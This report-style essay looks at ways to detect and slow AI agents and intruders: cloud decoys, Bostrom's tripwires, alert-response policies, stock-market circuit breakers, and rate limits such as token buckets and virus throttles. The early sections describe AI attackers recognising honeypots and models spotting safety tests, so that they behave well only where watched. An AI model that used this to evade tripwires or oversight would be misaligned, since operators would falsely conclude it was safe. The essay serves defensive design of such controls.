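In a more realistic setting, Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* (2026) reports 59 attacks on a replica of a company's cloud account. Tracebit sells decoys, so it has an interest in the result. Agents touched a decoy in every run. The median first touch came within five minutes for five of the six AI models tested, and after more than 12 minutes for the sixth, GPT-6 Astra. Agents achieved a goal in 11 of the 59 runs, compared with 58 of 60 without traps. Some of the traps also misled the agents, for example by labeling real weaknesses as honeypots, so early warning alone does not explain the drop.

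### Bostrom's tripwires and the problem of recognition

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom listed tripwires among the ways to limit what an AI can do, along with confining it and restricting its abilities. The AI need not know the tripwires exist. According to an article from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom wanted controls in place before an AI became superintelligent, since it might be impossible to control afterward. The word now also has another sense in AI policy. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) uses "tripwire capabilities" to mean dangerous abilities that would commit a developer to stronger safety measures.

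The main objection to Bostrom's tripwires is that a capable AI may recognize them and behave well only where it expects them. Its operators would then get no alarm and wrongly conclude that it was safe.

Some evidence supports this worry. In *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an AI attacker correctly identified 97 percent of one class of honeypots when its instructions listed clues to look for, and 19 percent when they did not. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes a similar problem in safety tests. OpenAI's training to reduce covert misbehavior also made models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing the test.

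An AI that recognizes a trap may still attack it. Prinos, Brush and Denton (2026), in *Hacking the Hackers*, gave 21 AI models descriptions of computer systems and asked what they would attack. The models chose traps 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for 47 human red-teamers. Even when a model had identified a trap in its reasoning, it still chose the trap 73 percent of the time. But this was a questionnaire, in which choosing a trap had no consequences, and the researchers work for a security company. The traps also did not measurably draw the models away from real weaknesses, so a defender should use them as alarms and still protect the real targets.

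An agent can also recognize a trap too late to avoid setting off the alarm. In *AgentLSD* (2026), AI security agents took the bait in 39 to 57 percent of runs that contained traps. Some then appeared to recognize the deception and moved on, but an alarm that fires on first contact would already have sounded. In the other runs the agents never touched the bait, so a single decoy is an unreliable alarm.

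These two replies depend on how current models behave, and better models or better instructions could weaken them. A stronger reply is to put the tripwire on a step the AI cannot avoid. If it needs a password and half of those it can find are fake, it has to risk the alarm or give up, even if it knows that some are traps. If it needs three passwords and has to guess, its chance of choosing three real ones is about one in eight. This works only if the AI cannot tell real passwords from fake ones and has no other way in. Designers could test the first condition by asking models to tell decoys from real credentials, much as *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes asking them to tell test data from records of real use.

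A superintelligence might still find a route that its designers overlooked. *Superintelligence 13* asks what people should do with a bad AI if the tripwire does work and they have it under control, since shutting it down does not make the next version safe.

### Matching the response to the confidence

Some alerts are much more reliable than others, so they should not all trigger the same response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alert is costly but ignoring alerts makes the detector useless, and it proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course. A defense can also respond at once but choose how strongly. It can log the alert, slow the activity down, pause it, or cut off the account or machine until somebody investigates.

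The right choice depends on how likely the alert is to be true, how much loss the response would prevent, and how much harm a mistake would do. The table uses hypothetical figures for one company.

| Response | Loss prevented if the alert is true | Cost if the alert is false | Best when the chance that the alert is true is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | $0 | $0 | Below 0.5% |
| Slow down | $2,000 | $10 | 0.5% to 3% |
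| Pause | $8,000 | $200 | 3% to 47% |
| Cut off | $10,000 | $2,000 | Above 47% |

About 1 percent of the alerts from the detector with 1,000 false alerts a day are true. Slowing the activity prevents an average loss of $20 per alert (1 percent of $2,000) and costs about $10 in false alarms (99 percent of $10). Pausing it would prevent an average loss of $80 but cost $198. The company should therefore slow the activity rather than pause it. If a decoy sets off an alert that is 98 percent likely to be true, the company should cut the attacker off.

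These ranges change with the stakes. If wrongly cutting off a hospital computer cost $20,000, the hospital should be at least 91 percent sure before cutting it off rather than pausing it. In a fast-spreading attack, a pause or cutoff prevents a much greater loss, so either makes sense at lower confidence.

A pause also gives people time to decide. In the stolen-records example, the intruder took 2,700 records while the company spent 45 minutes deciding whether to disconnect the server. If a program had paused the copying first, the company could have taken the same 45 minutes without losing more records.

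Someone also has to decide how a pause ends. Ghifiardi's defense blocked suspected attackers for 15 minutes, and in the cloud test a legitimate user completed all 100 requests while the attacker was blocked. A short block limits the harm to a user blocked by mistake, but an attacker can return when it expires. The defense that Roh and colleagues tested never moved a visitor from the copy back to the real application, so a misidentified legitimate user would have stayed in the copy until an operator intervened.

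## Halting activity: what trading halts have shown

Stock exchanges have relied for decades on the idea that a pause can limit harm while people decide what to do. The United States adopted market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, the year after a crash that many people blamed partly on computer programs. Exchanges publish their rules and record every order, so researchers can study in detail what happens when trading stops.

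### How a halt works

The US market-wide breakers compare the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, with its closing value on the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) gives three levels:

| Fall from the previous close | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 13% | All trading stops for at least 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

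The first two levels apply only until 3:25 p.m., and each can trip only once a day. After a 7 percent halt, trading stops again only if the index falls to 13 percent below the previous close.

During a halt, the exchange that lists a stock keeps accepting orders and cancellations but carries out no trades. It then reopens the stock with an auction, which looks for a single price that balances the waiting buy and sell orders. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (Connault, 2020) gives an example from March 9, 2020. Just before the reopening of QQQ, a fund dominated by large technology companies, the highest bid was $205 and the lowest offer was $187. In ordinary trading, those two orders would have matched at once. Buyers of about 25,000 shares would pay more than $193 and sellers of about 25,000 would accept less, so a price near $193 could satisfy both groups. If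 the exchange had resumed ordinary trading without an auction, the price of each trade would have depended on which orders happened to meet first.

At two of the smaller exchanges in the NYSE group, an auction price must fall within a set range. When an auction produces no such price, software widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

Single stocks have a separate mechanism called limit up-limit down. It bars trades outside a moving band around the stock's recent price, usually 5 or 10 percent either way. The band is based on trades in the previous five minutes, according to Sifat and Mohamad's *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (2020). If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes.

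The moving band catches sudden jumps but can miss a steady slide. A stock that lost 4 percent every five minutes could stay inside a 5 percent band and still lose 39 percent in an hour. The market-wide breakers would catch a similar slide in the index because they measure declines from a fixed point.

### What a pause can do when the traders are programs

The 1988 rules were meant to give people time to notice and respond to a sharp fall. Connault points out that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction. A much shorter pause can still help by breaking a feedback loop.

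Suppose a hundred programs each sell when the price drops by a further 1 percent. One sale sets off the next, and the price may fall a long way before many buyers send orders. If trading stops for a few seconds, the price cannot move, so the programs receive no new signal to sell, and buy orders can collect in the meantime. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare downward spirals in share prices to bank runs, in which people withdraw their money because they expect others to do the same.

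Longer pauses give people time to act. Kodres notes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that these pauses let buyers and sellers reconsider their orders. They also give clearing houses, which guarantee trades, time to check that their members can pay. A firm could use the same minutes to switch off a faulty program.

Connault found some signs of such human intervention in the 15-minute halt of March 9, 2020. At times many orders disappeared together while nothing else was happening in the market, as if somebody had stepped in. But traders also added orders throughout the halt, and a meaningful share of traders seemed to have software that could handle a halt, although the last market-wide one had been in 1997. Connault could not tell from the data whether the full 15 minutes had been useful.

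### From the 1987 crash to the flash crash

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. The Brady Commission, a presidential inquiry, partly blamed a strategy called portfolio insurance. Kodres explains that as share prices fell, investors using this strategy sold stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows a stock index. Their selling could push prices down further, which then required them to sell more. Later studies questioned how much this had contributed to the crash.

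The commission recommended halting the stock and futures markets together, because traders who cannot sell in one will turn to the other. It thought a pause could keep panic from driving prices lower than they needed to go, but it did not expect a pause to reverse a fall, and prices might still reopen lower.

The breakers first tripped on October 27, 1997, when the Dow fell 554 points. Connault reports a consensus afterward that the halt had been needless at best. The limits were set in points, and the Dow had risen so much in ten years that 554 points was only 7.2 percent. Percentage limits, the lowest of them 10 percent, replaced the point limits. A fixed limit becomes stricter as normal activity grows, and this applies equally to a cap on network traffic or on an agent's transactions.

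That turned out to be too loose on May 6, 2010, the day of the "flash crash". A fund manager's program was selling E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500. It sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., according to the official investigation by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as summarized in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Investors reducing their holdings, including the fund manager, sold about 80,000 in all, while investors adding to theirs bought only about 50,000.

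At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to the Institute for Financial Markets (2011), the safeguard trips when stop-loss orders would set off a cascade of sales at prices outside a permitted range. A stop-loss order is an instruction to sell if the price falls to a certain level. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

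The pause came at the day's low. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 as the price rose, so the recovery did not depend on identifying the program or shutting it down.

The five-second pause was too short for most people to work out what was happening, so this is the best example of a pause that helped at machine speed. But it is only one case, and the safeguard trips after an extreme fall, when prices may be about to rebound anyway. There is no way to test what prices would have done that afternoon without the pause.

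Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every E-mini transaction on May 6 and the three days before. The most active high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a day, kept the same trading pattern as prices fell and did not slow the decline.

The five-second pause also did not cover individual stocks, where a second shortage of buyers began at about 2:45. The New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism for slowing trade in a stock when its price moved quickly, but other exchanges did not. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports the regulators' hypothesis that this mismatch made matters worse. When one exchange slowed, sellers could send their orders to others, where fewer buyers might be waiting.

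The Dow fell as much as 9.2 percent during the flash crash, just short of the limit that would have triggered a market-wide halt, and many people concluded that a halt would have helped. The lowest limit later became a 7 percent fall in the broader S&P 500. A month after the crash, the SEC also approved pauses for single stocks. If a stock moved 10 percent in five minutes, every US exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Limit up-limit down later replaced this rule.

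### Knight Capital, where nothing stopped the program

Market-wide halts protect investors from a disorderly market, but a single firm can also need protection from its own software. On August 1, 2012, a fault at the broker Knight Capital turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to an update that a technician failed to install on one of eight servers. That server still held a function for dividing large orders into small ones, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had originally counted the shares filled and stopped when the large order was complete, but a change in 2005 disabled the count. It therefore kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled.

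Knight had several chances to notice the error. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails identifying it, but they were not designed as alerts and employees generally did not read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring program did not display that limit, gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and could not block orders.

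Most of the delay came after people noticed something was wrong. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Employees searched for the cause while the system kept trading, and at one point removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old function on those servers too.

Either of two simple automatic rules could have stopped the program early. One would have compared orders leaving the system with orders entering it, since a completed customer order should never produce more trades. The other would have blocked new orders once the account reached its $2 million limit. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have reached that limit in about a second.

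A halt by the exchange would have been a poor substitute, because exchanges watch prices and Knight's faulty orders did not move every price far enough to attract attention. Of the 154 stocks that the fault affected, the SEC found 37 in which the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight made more than half the trades.

A rule that the SEC adopted in 2010 already required brokers to have such controls. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under the rule. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when one of its systems traded on leftover test data, but it fixed that system without checking whether others could make a similar mistake.

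### August 2015 and China's four-day experiment

The single-stock pauses caused problems on August 24, 2015. US share prices dropped sharply at the opening, and exchanges paused individual stocks and funds more than 1,200 times that day. Many of the pauses affected exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares but trade like a single stock. Trading firms normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. With some shares in the basket paused or not yet trading, the firms struggled to work out its value or limit their own risk. The prices of some funds fell far below the value of the shares they held.

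Each pause followed its rule, but the rule was applied to each stock as if it were independent of the others. A similar problem could arise with AI agents that rely on each other's work, if a defense stops some of them and leaves the others running on missing or outdated information.

China introduced market-wide breakers on January 1, 2016, after its stock market had crashed the previous summer. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes. A 7 percent move ended trading for the day. Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, give the times at which the limits tripped:

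| Date | 5% limit | 7% limit | Trading time between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 4 | 1:12 p.m. | 1:33 p.m. | About 6 minutes |
| January 7 | 9:42 a.m. | 9:58 a.m. | About 1 minute |

On January 7, the market was open for about 13 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the breakers the next day, after the market had lost more than 10 percent of its value in four trading days.

The second limit was only two percentage points beyond the first, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt knew that a small further fall would end trading until the next day. In the United States, the first two limits are six points apart, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

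### March 2020 and the halts of 2026

The US breakers tripped four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, each time after a 7 percent fall. ConvexTrade's *circuit breaker* gives the dates as March 9, 12, 16 and 18, and lists no US market-wide halt since.

Connault judged that the first halt ran smoothly, but it came late. SPY, a fund that follows the S&P 500, was already down 7 percent at about 9:10 a.m., before the market opened. The official index used each stock's previous closing price until the stock had traded that day, and some took many minutes to open, so the breaker did not trip until 9:34:13. An index based on current prices would have tripped it at 9:30:01, more than four minutes earlier. The halt itself was fast by comparison. In one case, another exchange traded 100 eBay shares about 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq had stopped.

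On three of the four days, the market stayed near the 7 percent level for most of the rest of the session, according to NYSE figures that Kodres cites. On March 16 it later fell almost twice as far. The halts may have slowed the selling, but this record can't show what prices would have done without them.

Most of the recent experience with trading halts comes from South Korea. Its circuit breaker stops share trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the country's main index, has been down at least 8 percent for one minute. The breaker had tripped only six times before 2026, based on the count in Herald Business' *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026). On November 6 it tripped for the tenth time in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

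South Korea also has a "sidecar", which pauses only program trading. If KOSPI 200 futures move 5 percent and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends program trading in that direction for five minutes. Ordinary orders from individual investors and futures trading continue. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 KOSPI sidecars by late September, compared with 26 in all of 2008. The exchange activated a sidecar for the second session in a row on November 23, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026).

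Pausing trading programs often did not stop a fall. Lee (2026) reported in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* that on both July 28 and 29, a sidecar tripped early in the day and prices kept falling until the full circuit breaker stopped trading. Critics told Lee that orders build up during the five-minute pause and flood in afterward. Others thought that overpriced shares were bound to fall, whatever the rules. The sidecar is triggered by the size of a price move regardless of its cause, so it cannot distinguish between these cases.

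The United States adopted its own sidecar in 1988 and abandoned it in 1999. Hong Kong uses a gentler alternative. When the price of a major stock moves too far from its level five minutes earlier, the stock can trade only within a set price range for the next five minutes.

Two trading halts on March 4, 2026, were followed by different outcomes, so either one alone proves little about whether halts work. Conflict in the Middle East had set off heavy selling in Thailand and South Korea, and both markets halted trading after falling 8 percent. Thai shares recovered somewhat and closed down 5.58 percent. The president of the Thai exchange said the pause had slowed panic, according to The Nation's *SET says circuit breaker cooled panic as oil shock hit Thai stocks* (2026). MoneyWeek's *Stock market circuit breaker* (2026) reported that South Korean shares fell 12 percent that day despite the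 halt.

### The magnet effect

A nearby halt threshold can also speed up the trading that triggers the halt, a tendency called the magnet effect. The economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam gave an early formal account of it in 1994. As Jian and colleagues describe his model, some traders need to trade for reasons unrelated to the price. They would spread their trades over two periods if there were no breaker, but with one in place they trade early when the price nears the limit, because they may not be able to trade later.

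A hypothetical example shows the calculation. A fund has to sell 10,000 shares today. Selling them all at once would push the price down and cost the fund $1,000, while selling in two halves would cost only $500. But if a halt comes between the two sales, the fund is stuck with 5,000 shares, at an expected cost of $5,000. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

$500 + (chance of a halt × $5,000)

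Waiting is cheaper for the fund as long as the chance of a halt is below 10 percent. Above that, the fund sells everything immediately. Its sale pushes the price closer to the limit, which raises the chance of a halt for every other fund making the same calculation.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result with a model of a whole market. As the price approaches the limit, trading and volatility (the size of price swings) both rise sharply, which makes a halt more likely. The paper reports that market data support these predictions. An earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) also found that a breaker tends to lower the share price. Investors value shares partly because they can sell them, so the prospect of a halt makes shares less attractive.

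The choice of trigger may affect the strength of the magnet effect. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, by Lera, Sornette and Ulmann, finds that halts triggered by volatility do less harm of this kind than halts triggered by price. That result comes from a theoretical model, and none of the halts described here used a volatility trigger.

### Why the studies disagree

Evidence from real markets is mixed. Sifat and Mohamad's survey found inconsistent results, partly because market-wide halts are so rare that most researchers had studied limits on single stocks or futures. The Chinese and American halts since 2016 have allowed more direct tests.

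Jian and colleagues used second-by-second prices of Chinese stock index futures from late December 2015 to January 7, 2016, to measure how the market behaved as the CSI 300 approached a circuit-breaker limit. Sudden price jumps became more likely near the limit, but steady price falls did not, and ordinary volatility did not rise. In a comparison period without breakers, when the index moved far enough to have tripped one, there was no significant link between jumps and the distance to where the limit would have been. As a halt drew near, more traders wanted to trade immediately, but the supply of waiting orders did not grow to match.

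This comparison is the study's main strength, because it separates the effect of the limit from that of a falling market. But the breakers existed for only four days and tripped on two of them. Weak factory figures came out on January 4 and the central bank lowered the yuan's official reference rate on January 7, so Jian and colleagues' claim that no major economic news explains the falls is open to dispute. Wang, Kim and colleagues, in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also concluded that the halts failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment.

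The World Federation of Exchanges reported better results for the March 2020 halts in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. It compared trading before and after each halt in stocks just inside and just outside the S&P 500. On average, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. Traders also held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, so it has an interest in the result. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much conditions would have improved without a halt.

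*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* tries to separate the effects of halts from what would have happened without them. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a comparison group. The halts raised volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices immediately after trading resumed. They also increased trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The paper concludes that the halts made conditions worse at first but then helped to stabilize the market.

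| Study | Halts | Main comparison | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | China, 2016 | Periods with and without breakers | More price jumps near the limit |
| World Federation of Exchanges | US, 2020 | Before and after each halt | Less aggressive trading before halts, calmer markets after |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | US, 2020 | Difference-in-differences | Worse conditions at reopening, then more buying |

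The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. If Jian and colleagues had looked only at price trends and volatility, they would have found no magnet effect in China either. The difference-in-differences results mainly concern trading after a halt, so they are weak evidence of whether traders rushed to trade beforehand. Researchers disagree even about the same four American halts. Kodres saw large price falls that accelerated toward the limit and thought they showed the magnet effect.

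The halts also differed from one another. On March 9, 2020, share prices were already below the 7 percent limit when the market opened, so traders had little opportunity to rush to trade before the halt. Over the next four minutes, the official index fell toward the limit partly because it was catching up with prices that traders could already see. A study that treated this as a normal approach to the limit could easily overestimate or underestimate how much traders rushed.

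In China, the risk of losing the rest of the trading day gave traders a much stronger reason to hurry. Wang and colleagues note that individual investors also dominate the Chinese market, and they may react differently from professional firms. The evidence therefore fits a magnet effect that depends on the rules. It is probably strong when the limits are close together and the halt is long, and weak or absent when the pause is short and prices have plenty of room to move before the next one.

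### What carries over to AI agents

Knight's case applies most directly to AI agents. An agent that has gone wrong can repeat an action thousands of times while its operators look for the cause. A limit on its total spending, messages or deletions can stop it before anyone knows the cause. The limit must be able to block the action, because a screen that only displays the total would leave the operators in the same position as Knight's staff.

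Market-wide halts depend on all US exchanges stopping together, which leaves traders nowhere else in that market to go. Computer networks often lack such a chokepoint, so an intruder with several stolen passwords can move to another machine when a defender blocks the first. Stopping activity in only one place can redirect it, as may have happened when the New York Stock Exchange alone slowed trading in 2010.

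Most traders also want the market to survive. Even those who manipulate prices, for example by spoofing (placing orders they intend to cancel), need a working market to profit from. After the five-second pause in 2010, prices recovered because buyers saw an opportunity and came back. Nothing similar repairs a computer network during a pause. If the defender doesn't use the time, the intruder continues from the same place when the pause ends.

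Mistakes in a market are also often easier to undo than the theft of customer records, which a company cannot reverse. The NYSE's options exchanges, for example, cancel any trades that take place after a market-wide halt begins.

The magnet effect could be stronger for an adaptive attacker than for a trader. Traders who rush get a worse price, which gives them some reason to wait. An intruder who expects to be cut off soon may lose little by copying the most valuable files first and as fast as possible. The hidden and changing limits that Tomašev and colleagues propose would make it harder for the intruder to know when to rush.

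The proposed market of AI agents is the closest match to a stock exchange, because the agents would trade through shared infrastructure that could stop them all at once. Many would have a legitimate reason to want trading to resume. The market would need something like the reopening auction, since thousands of agents could otherwise send their delayed requests at the same instant.

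## Slowing activity: rate limits, throttles and speed bumps

A trading halt stops both harmful and harmless activity, so exchanges keep it for emergencies. A rate limit can stay on all the time, because a well-chosen one rarely affects people doing ordinary work. It also applies to everyone, so the defender does not have to identify the attacker or notice that an attack has begun.

Suppose a clerk looks up one customer record every 10 seconds, and an AI agent with a stolen password can look up 100 a second, which is 1,000 times as fast. If the database answers each account only once every five seconds, the clerk notices nothing, but the agent is now only twice as fast as the clerk. A faster agent would gain nothing, because it would spend the extra time waiting.

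In a steady attack, a rate limit reduces the harm done each minute, while a faster response shortens how long the harm lasts. A rate limit also helps in the attempts model, because the attacker gets fewer tries before a lockout takes effect. If the lockout comes ten minutes late, cutting the attacker from ten tries a minute to one lowers the attacker's chance of success from about 70 percent to about 25 percent.

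Rate limiting works only if harmful activity is much faster than normal activity. Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues state this condition for slowing computer worms in *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*. They also suggest that rate limits could apply to any attack or cascading failure that moves faster than people can respond.

### How a token bucket works

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token-bucket algorithm. It works like an allowance that builds up when nobody spends it, up to a maximum:

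1. Each user starts with a full bucket, here holding five tokens.
2. The software adds tokens at a steady rate, here one a second, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. Every action uses up one token.
4. When the bucket is empty, the software refuses further actions or makes them wait for new tokens.

In this example, a user makes three requests, pauses, and then starts sending ten a second.

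| Time | Tokens available | Requests | Allowed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 second | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 seconds | 4 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 seconds | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 seconds | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The first three requests go through without delay, as a normal user would expect. The later flood soon slows to one request a second. If the bucket holds b tokens and gains r tokens a second, then in t seconds

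most actions possible = b + r × t

Over the four seconds in the table, that is 5 + 4 = 9 requests, which matches the number allowed. Over an hour it is 3,605, whether the user can send ten requests a second or ten thousand.

The intruder in the stolen-records example copied one record a second, so this bucket would never have slowed the theft. A limit that allows short bursts of work may allow far too much over an hour. Designers can add a second, larger bucket that refills slowly. If it held 500 tokens and gained 20 an hour, the intruder could have copied about 520 records in the hour instead of 3,600.

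### The virus throttle

The virus throttle limits the rate of a computer's outgoing connections. It dates from 2002, when Williamson pointed out in *Throttling Viruses* that an infected machine tries to connect to as many different machines as it can, as fast as it can, while a healthy one connects more slowly and often returns to machines it has used recently.

*Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working throttle built at Hewlett-Packard. The program keeps a list of up to five addresses the computer has recently contacted, and connections to those go through at once. When the list is full, a request for any other address joins a queue, and the program releases one address from the queue each second. If the queue reaches 100 requests, the program blocks all further connections.

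The throttle therefore combines a rate limit with a circuit breaker. A person who opens several unfamiliar websites together may wait a few seconds, while a worm fills the queue and triggers the block. In laboratory tests, the throttle stopped the Nimda worm in a quarter of a second, after it had made one connection, and Slammer in 0.02 seconds, before it had made any. The throttle took 5.44 seconds to stop a test worm that made 20 attempts a second, and the worm made five connections in that time.

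A slower worm can avoid the block by making only one attempt a second. At two attempts a second, the queue would grow by one a second, so the worm would make about 100 connections before it was blocked.

But a worm that slow gives people time to respond. If every machine had limited Slammer to one new address a second instead of about 4,000, its doubling time would have grown from 8.5 seconds to about nine hours. Starting from one machine, it would have needed more than six days to infect 75,000. Balthrop and colleagues similarly estimate that a throttle would stretch Nimda's spread from a day to over a year.

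Those estimates are for a network in which every machine has a throttle. Twycross and Williamson also released Nimda on a network of 16 vulnerable machines, varied how many of them had a throttle, and repeated each test ten times.

| Machines with a throttle | Spread of the worm | Worm traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 16 machines in just over 20 minutes | Full |
| 25% | Little change | About 25% lower |
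| 50% | Little change | More than 50% lower |
| 75% | About half the machines in the same time, and not all 16 after 70 minutes | About 90% lower |
| 100% | No spread | Quickly fell to zero |

The throttle stops the machine it runs on from infecting others but does not protect that machine from infection, so a few machines without it can still infect the whole network. Installing it mainly benefits other people, which gives each owner a reason to leave the job to somebody else. A company that controls all its own computers can avoid this problem by installing it on all of them.

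The throttle appeared to inconvenience users only slightly. Researchers who ran it on their own machines reported no slowdown. When Twycross and Williamson ran recorded traffic from Hewlett-Packard's network through a simulated throttle, most of it passed without delay, and the throttle never mistook legitimate traffic for a worm. These were early results from one company in 2003, so a designer today would have to measure normal traffic again before choosing the limits.

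The throttle is also a poor defense against an intruder who needs only a few machines. Someone copying files from a single server could connect to it as often as they liked, because its address would be on the list.

### Speed bumps on a stock exchange

Some exchanges use delays to reduce the profit from being slightly faster than other traders. The best-known example is the American exchange IEX, which sends its members' messages along a 61-kilometer path. According to WatersTechnology's *IEX Hits Back at NYSE, Nasdaq*, this adds a delay of 350 microseconds (millionths of a second) in each direction. No person would notice that, and 2016 SEC staff guidance treats intentional delays of less than a millisecond as negligible.

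If a delay slowed everyone equally, the fastest trader would still arrive first. IEX's delay works because it does not apply to the market data the exchange itself receives.

Suppose a pension fund has a pegged order on IEX to buy shares at the best price any buyer is offering, currently $10.00. IEX changes the order's price automatically as the market moves. When buyers on other exchanges drop their price to $9.99, a fast trader who sees the drop might try to sell to the fund at $10.00 before IEX updates the order. Because of the delay, the trader's order takes 350 microseconds to arrive, and by then IEX has lowered the fund's price to $9.99. IEX does not need to know who the trader is or why they are selling.

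The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2020) notes that the delay alone does not protect fixed-price orders. Only the owner can change those orders, and the owner's message must also pass through the delay.

To protect more orders, IEX uses software that predicts when a price is about to change. In September 2019, its warning was on for an average of only 1.64 seconds per stock per day, or 0.007 percent of trading time. But 33.7 percent of the orders that could trade immediately arrived during those moments, which suggests that fast traders were targeting them. In 2020 the SEC approved a type of order that automatically moves to a safer price when the warning is on.

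Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that the warning also affected ordinary investors. It said that 15 percent of the orders it sent to IEX in May 2020 related to retail customers' trades arrived while the warning was on. A plain delay avoids this dispute because it does not distinguish between types of orders.

There is some evidence that IEX's approach reduced the reward for speed. IEX became a full exchange in stages, so *Intentional Access Delays, Market Quality, and Price Discovery* (Hu, 2019) could compare stocks that had switched with stocks that had not. Trading costs fell on average, and so did adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone who has newer information. The effect on how well prices reflected information was mixed.

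The delay may not explain all of the improvement. Hu found plausible evidence that becoming an exchange had also reduced the risk from "sweeps", orders that buy or sell everything available at a price on all exchanges at once.

The argument continued in court when IEX planned to use the same delay for trading options, which are contracts to buy or sell shares at a set price. In May 2026, a federal appeals court rejected Citadel Securities' challenge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). The court found substantial evidence that split-second advantages harm the options market. This finding supports the regulator's decision but does not measure how much the delay helps.

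### Trading in batches

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposes a larger change. Most exchanges process orders one at a time, so one trader's order comes first even when every trader sees the same news at the same moment. Competition among fast traders had only raised the speed needed to win the profits from being first, without making those profits smaller or less frequent.

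"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" recommends frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, and then matches them at a single price. Arriving earlier within a batch brings no advantage, so traders have to compete on price.

Suppose an exchange holds an auction every 100 milliseconds, and one trader reacts to news 0.1 milliseconds faster than another. The faster trader gains only if an auction falls between their two orders, which happens about once in 1,000 times. But a trader who reacts a full second faster can enter about ten auctions before the other responds. The exchange would need much longer intervals to remove a program's advantage over a person.

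Taiwan's stock exchange used longer intervals, holding auctions every five seconds from 2014 until it switched to continuous trading during the market turmoil of March 2020, according to BloombergQuint's *Taiwan Rolls Out New Trading System at Precisely Wrong Time*. No other major market had run auctions throughout regular trading.

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021) found in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* that adverse selection rose substantially after the switch to continuous trading, though reductions in other trading costs partly offset this. Trading volume also rose, and they thought the likely cause was fast traders exploiting outdated prices.

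Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) interprets the same switch more favorably. It compares Taiwan with Hong Kong to account for the pandemic, and reports higher volume, more stable prices and a smaller gap between buying and selling prices. Citadel Securities profits from continuous trading, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

The two studies differ on whether trading became cheaper. A smaller gap between buying and selling prices does not show that the reward for being fastest fell, and fast traders could account for the higher volume. The Taiwanese evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that batches reduce that reward, but does not establish whether they make a market better for everyone.

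### Budgets for AI agents

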